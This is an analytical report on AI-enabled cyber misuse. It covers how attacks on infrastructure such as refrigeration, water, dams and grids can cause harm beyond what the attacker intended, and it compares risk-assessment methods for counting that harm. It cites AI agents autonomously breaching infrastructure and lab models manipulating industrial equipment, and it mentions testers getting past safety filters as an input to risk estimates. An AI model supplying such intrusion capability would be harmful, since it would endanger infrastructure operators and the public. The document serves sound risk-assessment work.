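People were able to take over from the computers in Kyiv and, in a smaller case, in Muleshoe, Texas. A water tank in Muleshoe overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes in January 2024, and Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed responsibility for the attack. City officials disconnected the affected controls and ran the system by hand.

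Manual operation works only if enough trained people can reach the equipment in time. The technician in Athens needed two hours to regain control at one shop. If all 700 French sites had needed the same help and 100 technicians had been available (an assumed number), the work would have taken about 14 hours, not counting travel. Intermarché's food was lost after six hours. A repair method that works for one shop can fail when hundreds need it at once, so an assessor can't just multiply the damage from one incident by the number of sites.

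Physical processes often give staff some time to respond. Frozen food takes a while to thaw and a water tank takes a while to fill, whereas a computer can stop working at once. This delay helps only if somebody notices the problem. The shops in Athens and Stockholm both had equipment that warmed up overnight. The early shift in Athens may have been the main reason for the better result there, although the shop's owner didn't say when the attack began.

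#### Spare capacity

The harm from an attack on physical equipment depends partly on the surroundings. In April 2025, attackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and released about 500 liters of water a second for four hours. Nobody was hurt, because the riverbed could carry up to 20,000 liters a second. The same release into a river that was already almost full could have caused a flood.

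Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers and said that such operations were meant to create fear. If that was the aim, the attackers may not have cared whether the water did any damage, and the attack could have succeeded by attracting publicity even if it failed to cause a flood.

The affected French supermarkets lost their stock, but most people could still buy food. Reuters described the first 350 affected supermarkets as a small fraction of the country's total, and most shops would still have been open if that number had doubled. Similarly, Poland didn't lose the electricity from its wind and solar farms, because they could keep generating without their usual communications.

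#### Repairs before the next attack

The October attack gave other countries about three weeks' warning. British supermarkets diverted their IT teams to fix a flaw discovered in late October and secured tens of thousands of refrigerators, according to *Tens of thousands of UK fridges secured from hackers in secret drive* (Ingham, 2026). The repairs may have spared Britain some of the spoilage reported elsewhere in Europe, but the benefit is hard to measure because the attackers might not have targeted British stores.

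There had been a warning six weeks before the French attack. In late August, about a dozen US military grocery stores lost food after similar refrigeration problems, The Jerusalem Post notes. The harm from one incident therefore depends partly on whether the owners of similar equipment learned from the previous one, a factor that neither a model's score on a cyber range nor an attacker's intentions would capture.

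#### Luck

In Kyiv and at the Saudi refinery, errors in the attackers' software apparently prevented a worse result. Attackers can correct such errors, so similar errors may not limit the next attack. A well-designed safety system should also help against the next attacker, although that attacker may try to disable it.

The refinery's owners were also fortunate that Triton caused a second shutdown. Nobody recognized the attack after the first one, in June 2017, and the intruders kept their access until August. If their software had worked properly after June, they might have remained hidden and been able to disable the safety system when they chose.

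### How much can a handful of cases show?

The cases here are two waves of refrigeration attacks, the French mill, the Los Angeles meat plant, Muleshoe, Bremanger, Kyiv, Triton and Poland. None became a catastrophe. But nine cases without one are weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. If each attack had a 28 percent chance of becoming catastrophic, all nine would still avoid it about 5 percent of the time:

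(1 − 0.28)^9 ≈ 0.05

Twenty-eight percent is far too high for a reasonable estimate. The calculation shows only that these cases alone can't rule it out with much confidence. Even that conclusion assumes the nine attacks are independent and representative of all attacks on physical equipment, and they are neither. The two refrigeration waves may have had the same author, and Cyber Army of Russia Reborn accounts for three of the other cases. Most of the nine also received attention because something visible happened.

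START's much larger collection can't fill the gap, because it records motives but not how much damage each attacker wanted.

Evidence of what the attackers intended is weakest in the cases where the harm may have exceeded their intent. Nobody has established that the French fires or the ammonia leak in Los Angeles were unintended. The evidence is better for Kyiv, Triton and the Polish heating plant, where investigators could study what the attackers' software was built to do. In the documented cases, attacks on physical equipment fell short of the attackers' apparent aims more often than they exceeded them.

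That pattern may partly reflect what investigators can infer from an attacker's software. If it was built to disable a safety system, they can tell what the attacker was trying to do even if the attack failed. But software that raises the temperature in a freezer doesn't show them whether its author considered the risk of fire. Investigators will therefore find it easier to show that a sophisticated attack fell short of what the attacker intended than that an ordinary one went beyond it.

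The refrigeration attacks are also limited as evidence about AI misuse. After the November attacks, Katrien Eggers, a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity center, said AI was contributing to the growing number of incidents, but she didn't say these attackers had used it. The attacks are still useful for estimating the harm once someone gains control of physical equipment, whatever tools they used.

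## Does AI make unintended escalation more or less likely?

An attack escalates when it does much more harm than the attacker intended. AI could change how many attacks people attempt, how likely each one is to escalate, or both. Even if AI made each attack slightly less likely to escalate, it could still lead to more escalations by making attacks ten times as common.

### More attempts

If each attack has a small, independent probability e of escalating, the chance that at least one of n attacks does so is:

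1 − (1 − e)^n

Nobody has measured e, so the rates below are only illustrations.

| Number of attacks | If 1 in 1,000 escalates | If 1 in 2,000 escalates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 39 percent |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9 percent | 99.3 percent |

Suppose AI halves the chance that any one attack escalates but raises the number of attacks from 100 to 1,000. The chance of at least one escalation would rise from 10 percent to 39 percent. To offset a tenfold rise in attacks, AI would have to cut the chance per attack to about a tenth of its original level.

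There are good reasons to expect more attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, argues that a shortage of skilled labor has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that AI is removing this limit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that criminals can profit even when few attempts succeed, if each attempt is cheap enough. Cheap attempts would also mean many more failed intrusions, and SaferAI's risk models leave out the damage these cause.

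The formula probably overstates the chance of at least one escalation, because attacks aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the systems under attack are fragile and one attack in 100 escalates, and a 90 percent chance that they are robust and none does. The average rate is still one in 1,000. But 1,000 attacks have only a 10 percent chance of causing any escalation, and if they cause one, they will probably cause about ten.

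The attacks that AI adds may also differ from today's. If AI mostly helps beginners attack small firms that few others depend on, the new attacks could escalate at a much lower rate than current ones.

### Unfamiliar equipment and less time to stop

The American consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial control systems in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They got from the edge of a network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, navigated unfamiliar systems, and moved physical equipment.

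The December 2025 advisory on pro-Russian hacktivists described attackers who often misunderstood the processes they targeted. AI could enable many more people like them to manipulate industrial equipment. The laboratory test is weaker evidence about whether the models could have warned those people of the consequences, because moving a machine doesn't require knowing how that will affect the rest of the plant or its customers, and this laboratory had no customers. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from striking results.

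AI's speed could make mistakes harder to stop. Italy's national incident response team has seen AI agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agents changed tactics within seconds and worked in parallel without human input. A supervisor would have little time to notice that they had entered the wrong organization. Robert Morris tried to stop his worm in 1988 after he saw what it was doing, but he was too late.

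### Many similar devices at once

In August 2026, US agencies warned of an AI-backed campaign against a common type of industrial device used in energy, water and other industries (Jones, 2026, *AI-backed campaign*). When many organizations use the same device, an attacker who has worked out how to disrupt one can often disrupt others, and AI makes the attack easier to repeat.

Simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same number spread over a year. Suppose a town has ten supermarkets, and if any two close, the others can serve their customers. Everyone can still buy food if five supermarkets close in different months, but if all five close on the same day, the customers of at least three have nowhere to buy it.

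The August warning is evidence that attackers are using AI to target many similar devices, but not that they have made many fail at once. Attackers don't need AI to do that. The refrigeration attacks of fall 2026 hit hundreds of stores, and nobody has publicly shown that the attackers used AI.

### Outages caused by rushed repairs

Defenders can also cause cascades. Within about a week in November 2026, separate outages hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told House lawmakers that the outages were "associated with maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated attack (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed new technology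 placed "on top of really old computer systems" (Tangermann, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, 2026).

The more specific explanation for the outages is that organizations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with private talks, who said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress this. It also reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, which makes their claims more plausible.

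Suppose each fix had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, a figure invented for illustration. Then 170 fixes would have a 1.7 percent chance of causing at least one, and 1,400 would have a 13 percent chance. If haste doubled the risk of each fix, the chance for 1,400 would rise to 24 percent. Microsoft tests and releases many fixes together, so this calculation is simplified, but more fixes still create more opportunities for mistakes.

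The evidence on the individual outages is less clear. The ground stop followed work on a network upgrade, Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each outage had a different cause. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained to ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages beyond saying that patches had caused them. An independent explanation may take a while because, as Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, the federal board that reviews major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025.

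Rushed patching is therefore a plausible way for AI to cause escalation, but no one has publicly established how much it contributed to the November outages. They also weren't misuse, since nobody attacked. An assessor could still count them as a harm from releasing a model that finds flaws quickly, provided the assessor also counts the attacks the repairs prevent.

Organizations will probably stay under pressure to patch quickly. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency wants them to install critical patches within 24 hours (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). That deadline leaves less time for staged releases like the ones CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 outage, but a longer one gives attackers more time to exploit unpatched flaws.

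### Can AI help attackers limit the damage?

A model that can map an unfamiliar network might also be able to identify who depends on that network, which some attackers would want to know. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, DarkSide promised to start checking its partners' targets, and an AI model could do much of that checking. A model might also have helped Morris see that his worm would copy itself too often.

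This argument is reasonable, but it has much less evidence than the argument that AI helps attackers succeed. Booz Allen's test and AISI's cyber ranges measure whether a model reaches its objective, not how well it predicts side effects. An attacker also has to ask for a prediction and care about the answer, which extortionists trying to avoid police attention have much more reason to do than saboteurs who don't mind who gets hurt.

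Fewer mistakes could also mean more harm, because attackers' mistakes have sometimes protected their victims, as they apparently did in Kyiv and at the Saudi refinery.

The poorly informed attacker from the earlier example aims for $100,000 of damage but fails four times in five. When an attack succeeds, it is equally likely to cause $1 million or $10,000. Suppose AI raises the success rate from one in five to four in five.

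| | Success rate | Damage when the attack succeeds | Average damage per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 percent | $1 million or $10,000 | $101,000 |
| AI improves success only | 80 percent | $1 million or $10,000 | $404,000 |
| AI improves success and control | 80 percent | Always $100,000 | $80,000 |

In this example, AI quadruples the average damage if it only helps the attacker succeed, but reduces it by about a fifth if it also gives the attacker perfect control. Real attackers would fall somewhere in between. Current tests provide a good deal of evidence about the success rate but very little about control, so assessors should be cautious about assuming the lower figure.

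### What do defenders gain?

AI can also help defenders find faults before attackers do and repair systems faster after an attack. At Colonial Pipeline, a tool that reliably determined within an hour whether the malware had reached the pipeline's controls might have prevented much of the fuel shortage.

In the branching model of cascades, better containment that cuts λ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average cascade from 10 failures to 5. That would offset a doubling in the number of cascades that attackers start, at least if harm is proportional to the number of failures.

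However, *One does not simply defend agentically* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2026) argues that defenders can't simply copy what attackers do, although they can still do much with AI agents. One likely difficulty is that a defender's agent could cause an outage on the defender's own network, while an attacker can let an agent experiment on someone else's. Defenders may therefore need to test an agent's actions or have a person approve them, which takes time.

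The security experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) argue that organizations can largely control the threat with established security practices. Florian Schütz, who runs the Swiss agency, similarly says that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. But an organization that follows these practices and fixes its flaws can still lose money when a careless supplier goes down.

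### What happened in late 2026?

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in cyber operations. It also reported that it was uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because causation is hard to establish. For example, *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Most of that period came before AI agents could do much hacking, so a further rise in large losses wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

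The February report also said that AI systems couldn't yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. That is now out of date, and there is stronger evidence that attacks have become more common.

#### Switzerland

On November 24, the Swiss agency announced the country's first confirmed attacks using AI agents. In its notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the agency reported that every attack it then knew of had compromised the victim's computers. Two days later, Schütz gave a slightly different count in a broadcast interview, saying that attackers had succeeded in four of five cases. Three of the five targets were critical infrastructure operators, and the attackers got into two of those three. The Hacker News reports no major disruption.

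Four successful attacks are far too few to estimate an escalation rate, so the lack of disruption is only mildly reassuring. Even if half of all successful attacks caused a major disruption, there would be a 6 percent chance of seeing none in four. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, the agency would need to see about 3,000 successful attacks with no escalation. Some effects may also not have appeared yet, because the Swiss organizations had reported the attacks only days earlier.

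Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or established what they wanted. They failed if they wanted to stop a service, but if they were after data, the absence of an outage may mean the attack went as planned.

The Swiss cases are better evidence about the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add 1.2 attempts a year worldwide at infrastructure and national-scale attacks. Switzerland alone received reports of three AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure operators within days. The comparison isn't exact, because the estimate covers attempts to cause billions of dollars in damage and the Swiss intruders may have had much smaller aims. But an intruder with small aims can still set off a large disruption, so assessors have reason to count such attempts.

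#### The United Kingdom

The same week, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency also thought AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and attributed the change to greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost.

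This supports the view that AI raises the number of attacks more than it changes what each one can do. If so, the repeated-attempts calculation is a reasonable first approximation, with n rising and e staying roughly the same.

According to The Hacker News, some of the British incidents caused downtime on internet-connected services. It isn't clear whether the attackers intended this. An agent looking for a way into a website could accidentally overload it with requests.

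The NCSC also expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and has called for urgent investment in resilience (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Such attacks can range from a stolen password to a regional blackout, so the forecast is a better guide to how likely attempts are than to how much damage they would do.

#### The United States

On December 5, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), describes how they automated intrusions, from scouting a target to stealing its data. Data theft can be very costly, but it doesn't usually stop a service that others depend on.

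The FBI named no victims in its warning, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organizations. Without a total or a damage figure, we can't calculate from these statements how often such attacks escalate.

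The British, Swiss and American agencies all describe attackers using AI to break into more places, faster. None of them describes a confirmed cascade that an AI-assisted attacker started by accident. This is weak evidence that such cascades are rare, because only a few months have passed and few details are public, but it does count against the idea that AI-assisted attacks routinely cause them.

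### How hard would it be to cause $100 billion of damage?

In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That blackout would be about 10,000 times larger than any caused by a cyberattack on record.

The scenario amounts to 700 million person-days without power, at a cost of about $143 per person-day. One ten-thousandth of that is 70,000 person-days, or 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

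This gap exists partly because attackers have seldom seriously tried to bring down a grid. McDonnell (2026) reports in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, though a senior energy official told him the threat was escalating. Accidents have caused far larger grid failures than any attack, as in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

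Van der Merwe found no single technical skill that an attacker must have to carry out the $100 billion attack. The main obstacle is coordinating many different abilities against dozens to hundreds of targets, and one lucky fault would not give an attacker the operational capacity to do that.

He concludes that AI developers shouldn't use the $100 billion scenario to trigger costly safeguards designed specifically for it. An AI system that let low-skilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but outside a war, fear of retaliation seems to hold them back. It is therefore unclear how much AI assistance would add to the risk. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage appear qualitatively easier, and he suggests they may be a more useful basis for capability thresholds.

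The lower figure is also closer to what an unintended cascade might cost. Suppose a fault cut off power for a day to 50 million people, about as many as lived in the area of the 2003 blackout. At $143 per person, the damage would be about $7 billion. The true cost could be quite different, since a week without power probably does more harm per day than a single day does. But the calculation shows how a blackout could spread across a huge area and still cause far less than $100 billion in damage.

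GovAI's study concerns deliberate attacks, so it doesn't measure the chance of an accidental catastrophe. Still, if a skilled attacker would struggle to cause $100 billion of damage on purpose, someone who wanted a brief local outage is very unlikely to cause that much by accident. The study covers only the US grid, and a fault in software that millions of organizations share could spread without the attacker coordinating it. But CrowdStrike's faulty update cost the largest US companies an estimated $5.4 billion, far less than $100 billion.

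The claim that small attacks easily become catastrophes is therefore weak if a catastrophe means $100 billion of damage, and weaker if it means the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It is more plausible at the $1 billion threshold in California's law, since NotPetya and the Jaguar Land Rover attack are both estimated to have cost more than that. But "easily" is too strong even at that threshold, because the vast majority of attacks cost far less.

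## How can an assessment count harm the attacker did not intend?

To count unintended harm, an assessor has to keep following a disruption after the attacker's plan ends. One simple tool is an event tree, which maps the branching sequences that could follow a single event. Murray and colleagues contrast it with a fault tree, which starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

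Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker wants to do $1 million of damage to a company. There is a 10 percent chance that the disruption spreads to the company's customers, and if it does, a 10 percent chance that it then spreads across the region.

| Outcome | Probability | Damage | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 90 percent | $1 million | $0.9 million |
| Spreads to customers | 9 percent | $20 million | $1.8 million |
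| Spreads across the region | 1 percent | $500 million | $5.0 million |
| Total | 100 percent | | $7.7 million |

The expected loss is $7.7 million, which is 7.7 times what the attacker intended, and about 65 percent of it comes from the rarest branch. An assessor could use this figure as h, the harm per success, in the N × P × h formula. But it depends heavily on the 1 percent probability assigned to the rarest branch. The next table varies that probability and adjusts the contained branch's to keep the total at 100 percent.

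| Chance of regional spread | Expected loss | Share from the regional branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | $5.2 million | 48 percent |
| 1 percent | $7.7 million | 65 percent |
| 2 percent | $12.7 million | 79 percent |

By comparison, doubling the damage in the contained branch, by far the most common outcome, adds only $0.9 million.

It would take many such disruptions to learn which row is right. The chance that none of 100 would spread regionally is 61 percent in the top row, 37 percent in the middle and 13 percent at the bottom. An assessor who had seen no regional spread in 100 disruptions couldn't confidently rule out any of the rows.

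### Starting from the consequences

*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes a four-step method that Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, developed for organizations that run critical infrastructure. A team decides which functions must not fail, maps what those functions depend on, works out how an attacker could disrupt them, and changes the engineering to remove or interrupt the attack path. The team assumes throughout that a skilled and determined attacker will get in.

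The guide to the first step, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tells teams to concentrate on impact and not on aspects of likelihood such as intent. Teams collect ideas from past accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks, and keep the events that someone could cause through computers. They then give each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria and weight the results:

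Score = 3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × confidence in the restored system + 2 × safety + 1 × cost

In the guide's worked example, a system failure that cost $42 million gets 38 out of a maximum of 70 points, or 54 percent. Organizations can choose their own criteria and weights.

This method works well for deciding what to protect first, but it is less suited to estimating total harm because each organization does its own scoring. A team can exclude systems it doesn't control, such as its water supply. The cost criterion covers only the organization's own losses, and the safety criterion leaves out harm from a prolonged outage. The area criterion counts customers who lose service, so the score does include some harm to outsiders.

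The scale also has a ceiling. In the example for electric utilities, any loss of more than 1,500 megawatts of demand gets the top mark for area. A 1,600-megawatt blackout would get the same mark as the 2003 North American blackout, which was almost 40 times larger. The score also doesn't include dollars or probabilities, so nobody can convert it into expected harm.

Oberhaus, writing for the laboratory, reports that it has carried out more than 35 engagements with utilities and defense installations. That shows the method is practical, but not how much harm it has prevented. The method also creates a risk because, according to the guide to its second step, an attacker could use the information a team gathers as a roadmap. An AI developer that assembled similar information for many industries would have to guard it closely.

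### Looking for unsafe control

Nancy Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, also starts from the losses people want to prevent. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes four steps:

1. Agree on the losses and on the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what gives instructions to each part of the system and what feedback they receive.
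3. Identify control actions that could be unsafe, such as shutting down a service too late or keeping it off for too long.
4. Work out what could lead to those actions.

Analysts consider an attacker only at the last step, as one possible cause alongside confused operators, bad management and software that works as designed but in the wrong circumstances. They treat intentional and unintentional causes alike, so they don't need to know how much damage the attacker wanted.

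STPA suits cases like Colonial Pipeline, where staff shut down the pipeline themselves because they couldn't tell how far the attack had spread. An analyst would treat that shutdown as a control action and look at the missing information that led to it. A model of only the attacker's steps could easily omit the shutdown.

The analysis produces a list of scenarios and design changes, without probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety limits, not by the probability and severity of failures. The list is useful to an engineer who can change the system, but a developer can't directly compare it with a threshold in dollars. The analysis can also miss a cascade if the control structure covers only the company.

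Leveson's best evidence comes from a fertilizer plant. Before it opened, experts applied HAZOP, an established method in which a team looks for deviations from normal operation. They proposed 436 actions but missed a requirement, and that omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire. A separate team that did not know about the fire then applied STPA, and Leveson reports that the comparison revealed important gaps in the HAZOP results. This test was fairer than most, but it involved only one plant. Leveson, who developed STPA, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist.

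*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to the process of developing and integrating an AI system. A misuse assessor would have to extend the control structure much further, to the organizations that a model's users might attack and the others that depend on those organizations.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely and how severe accidents are. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) turned this method into a workbook for general-purpose AI models, which they also offer as a way to meet parts of the EU's Code of Practice.

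Assessors work through a model's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from each of these to a harm, using whatever evidence bears on each step. For example, if testers got past a safety filter 30 percent of the time, assessors can use that figure for one step in a misuse scenario. They give every scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The assessors then produce a report card and a log of their reasoning.

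Wisakanto and colleagues list "propagation operators", ways for harm to spread or grow, to help assessors think about cascades. These include correlation, where many organizations have the same weakness, and accrual, where small harms add up. The list is the most explicit treatment of spreading harm among the AI methods described here. But it is optional, and an organization short of time can choose a version of the method without it. Murray and colleagues also find the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming".

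Broad likelihood levels are a sensible response to uncertainty, because they don't imply that anyone knows a rare probability exactly, but they can hide large differences in expected loss. If a level ran from 0.3 to 3 percent, the regional branch of the event tree would stay in it whether the true probability was 0.5, 1 or 2 percent. Across the whole level, the expected loss would range from $4.2 million to $17.7 million.

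When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. Suppose five assessors put the chance of regional spread at 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 4 percent. The middle estimate gives an expected loss of $7.7 million and the highest gives $22.7 million. The rule guards against overlooking a danger that only one person has noticed, but the more people an organization consults, the higher its estimate tends to be. The report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, not their total, so many moderate harms can look no worse than one moderate harm.

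Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and hard to validate, especially where assessors have to judge how a technical failure would spread through society.

### Bayesian networks

An event tree has fixed probabilities, whereas those in a Bayesian network depend on conditions that an assessor can investigate. Each node is a variable with several possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which. Jackson and colleagues propose setting the probabilities from model tests, incident data and expert judgment, and having a program recalculate the whole network whenever new evidence arrives. The output might be the probability that a model's risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

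Suppose the 1 percent chance of regional spread is an average of two situations. Four times out of five, a supplier's backup works and the chance of spread is 0.25 percent. Otherwise the backup is broken and the chance is 4 percent.

| What the assessor knows | Chance the backup is broken | Chance of regional spread | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the backup | 20 percent | 1 percent | $7.7 million |
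| An inspector found it working | 0 | 0.25 percent | $4.0 million |
| An inspector found it broken | 100 percent | 4 percent | $22.7 million |
| An earlier disruption spread across the region | 80 percent | 3.25 percent | $18.9 million |

The last row assumes that nobody has repaired the backup since. One regional outage more than triples the estimated chance that the next disruption will also spread, because the outage is evidence that the backup is broken. The table also shows which fact is worth investigating.

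Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work that used these networks to model how a failure in one industrial unit can set off failures in others. But their own case study is about phishing, so the method has yet to be applied to cascades from AI misuse.

They also describe serious limits. Many networks, like SaferAI's models, treat each step as either a success or a failure. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Someone also has to keep the network up to date, including its structure. Coupled systems are harder still to model because a power grid and the computers that control it depend on each other, and a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops. Modelers can represent successive moments separately, but then they must estimate many more probabilities.

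### What insurers test and what they exclude

Insurers and financial regulators also use stress scenarios, which can avoid the need to estimate probability. They choose a severe event, such as a long outage at a supplier that thousands of firms share, and assume it has happened, without needing to know whether an attacker caused it or what the attacker wanted. An insurer then adds up the claims it would have to pay, while a regulator might have banks show how they would restore service and absorb the losses.

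The test estimates the loss from one event but not how likely that event is. It covers only the losses that matter to whoever runs it, and it misses events that nobody thought to include.

Insurers worry about such events because one event can lead to claims on many policies, a problem known as accumulation. BIS, an international institution owned by central banks, notes that modern attacks can hit several organizations at once, and that widespread outages with no attacker can also be systemic. *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023), a report for the insurance industry, lists infrastructure failure and supply chain disruption among the main pathways to accumulation. The report also says that scarce loss history and complex interdependencies make pricing difficult.

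Data on ordinary losses are better, but estimates still differ widely. Pain and Romanosky (2026) put the median annual loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, and the average among the largest tenth of loss events in 2024 at more than $28 million. The median in the IMF's data was about $0.4 million. An assessor's estimates for even the common branches of an event tree therefore depend on whose records the assessor uses.

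Many insurers exclude infrastructure failures from their cyber policies. In a 2026 report described by Global Reinsurance, the broker Lockton Re found that the wording of these exclusions for utilities, telecoms and financial infrastructure varies widely between policies. Lockton Re calculated that the exclusions could reduce the ratio of insurers' claims to premiums by a fifth at the level of loss expected once in 50 years. For example, claims would fall from 150 percent of premiums to 120 percent.

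Insurers' exclusions are good evidence that they fear losses that arrive together, but weaker evidence that such losses are impossible to price. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. The average annual bill is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 is only about 0.2 percent. If one infrastructure failure triggers them all, the average is still $10 million, but there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion bill. The insurer could know that probability exactly and still refuse the business, because it would need access to $1 billion in case of a claim.

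Insurance exclusions also leave a gap in an assessor's data. Losses that no policy covers don't appear in insurance claims, so damage figures based on claims will tend to omit the infrastructure failures that matter most for cascades. An article in Insurance Journal (2023) warned that exclusions tend to describe specific scenarios, which leaves gaps between them. An assessor's list of possible cascades could have the same problem.

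### Can an assessment count too much?

Someone who counts every imaginable consequence can justify restricting almost anything. Suppose a critic argues that an AI coding assistant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of setting off a $1 trillion disaster. That claim adds $1 million a year to the assistant's expected harm. A hundred similar claims, none of which anyone can test, would add $100 million a year.

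Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for global catastrophes, the size of the possible harm and a reasoned case that it could happen matter more than a precise probability. They also think a lack of data calls for more precaution. This is reasonable when there is a credible path to the disaster. Without one, the same argument could also justify leaving the assistant unrestricted, because restricting it might have a one-in-a-million chance of depriving a defender of the tool that would have prevented a $1 trillion disaster. These speculative harms cancel out, and an assessor who counts only one of them can reach whichever conclusion they prefer.

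Restrictions also have more ordinary drawbacks. A company that can't use a strong model to find its own flaws, for example, may stay vulnerable for longer.

Assessors can limit the problem by including a branch only if they can name the dependency through which harm would spread and point to a comparable case or a tested model. CrowdStrike's faulty update supports a branch in which shared software fails in many organizations at once, but nothing comparable supports one in which a local outage costs $1 trillion. Evidence can also indicate where a branch should end. NotPetya's losses, for example, apparently stopped at the victims' direct customers. This rule will miss some unprecedented cascades, so assessors might describe the excluded branches separately without assigning them probabilities.

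Invented probabilities also make an estimate look more precise than it is. A reader who sees "$7.7 million" in a report may assume that somebody measured it, although most of it comes from multiplying $500 million by a guessed probability.

### A multiplier, a lower threshold or a range?

An assessor who suspects that an estimate leaves out cascades could multiply the harm per success, lower the damage threshold, or report a range. The table applies each response to the event tree, starting from an estimate that counts only the intended $1 million and a threshold for action of $10 million per success.

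| Response | Result | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply harm by 5 | $5 million, compared with $10 million | Easy to add to an existing model | The multiplier comes from a few unusual cases |
| Lower the threshold to $2 million | $1 million, compared with $2 million | Requires no estimate for each cascade | Applies equally to attacks that can't spread |
| Report a range | $5.2 million to $12.7 million, compared with $10 million | Shows that the decision depends on a guess | Someone still has to decide |

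The first two responses are arithmetically the same, since multiplying the harm by five has the same effect on the decision as dividing the threshold by five. Both give the wrong answer here if the true chance of regional spread is 2 percent. A multiplier can at least vary with the target, so an assessor could use a higher one for a supplier with thousands of customers. Lowering the threshold is more openly a policy choice.

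Nobody has a reliable multiplier. The NotPetya estimates imply about five, while the Jaguar Land Rover estimates imply less than two. A multiplier also counts some spillover twice if the damage figures already include it. And it treats every successful attack as a $5 million loss, although most in the event tree cost $1 million and a few cost $500 million, so it is poorly suited to a law that applies to single incidents.

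A lower threshold, such as the $10 billion that GovAI suggests, doesn't help either if the model leaves out very large losses altogether.

A range seems the best default, provided the assessment also gives the probability that a single incident will exceed the threshold. If the threshold were $4 million or $15 million, the whole range would fall on one side and the uncertain 1 percent wouldn't matter. With a threshold of $10 million, the uncertain 1 percent determines which side the estimate falls on. Developers should commit in advance to what they will do when the range spans the threshold, since otherwise they can choose whichever end suits them.

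### What would incident reports need to record?

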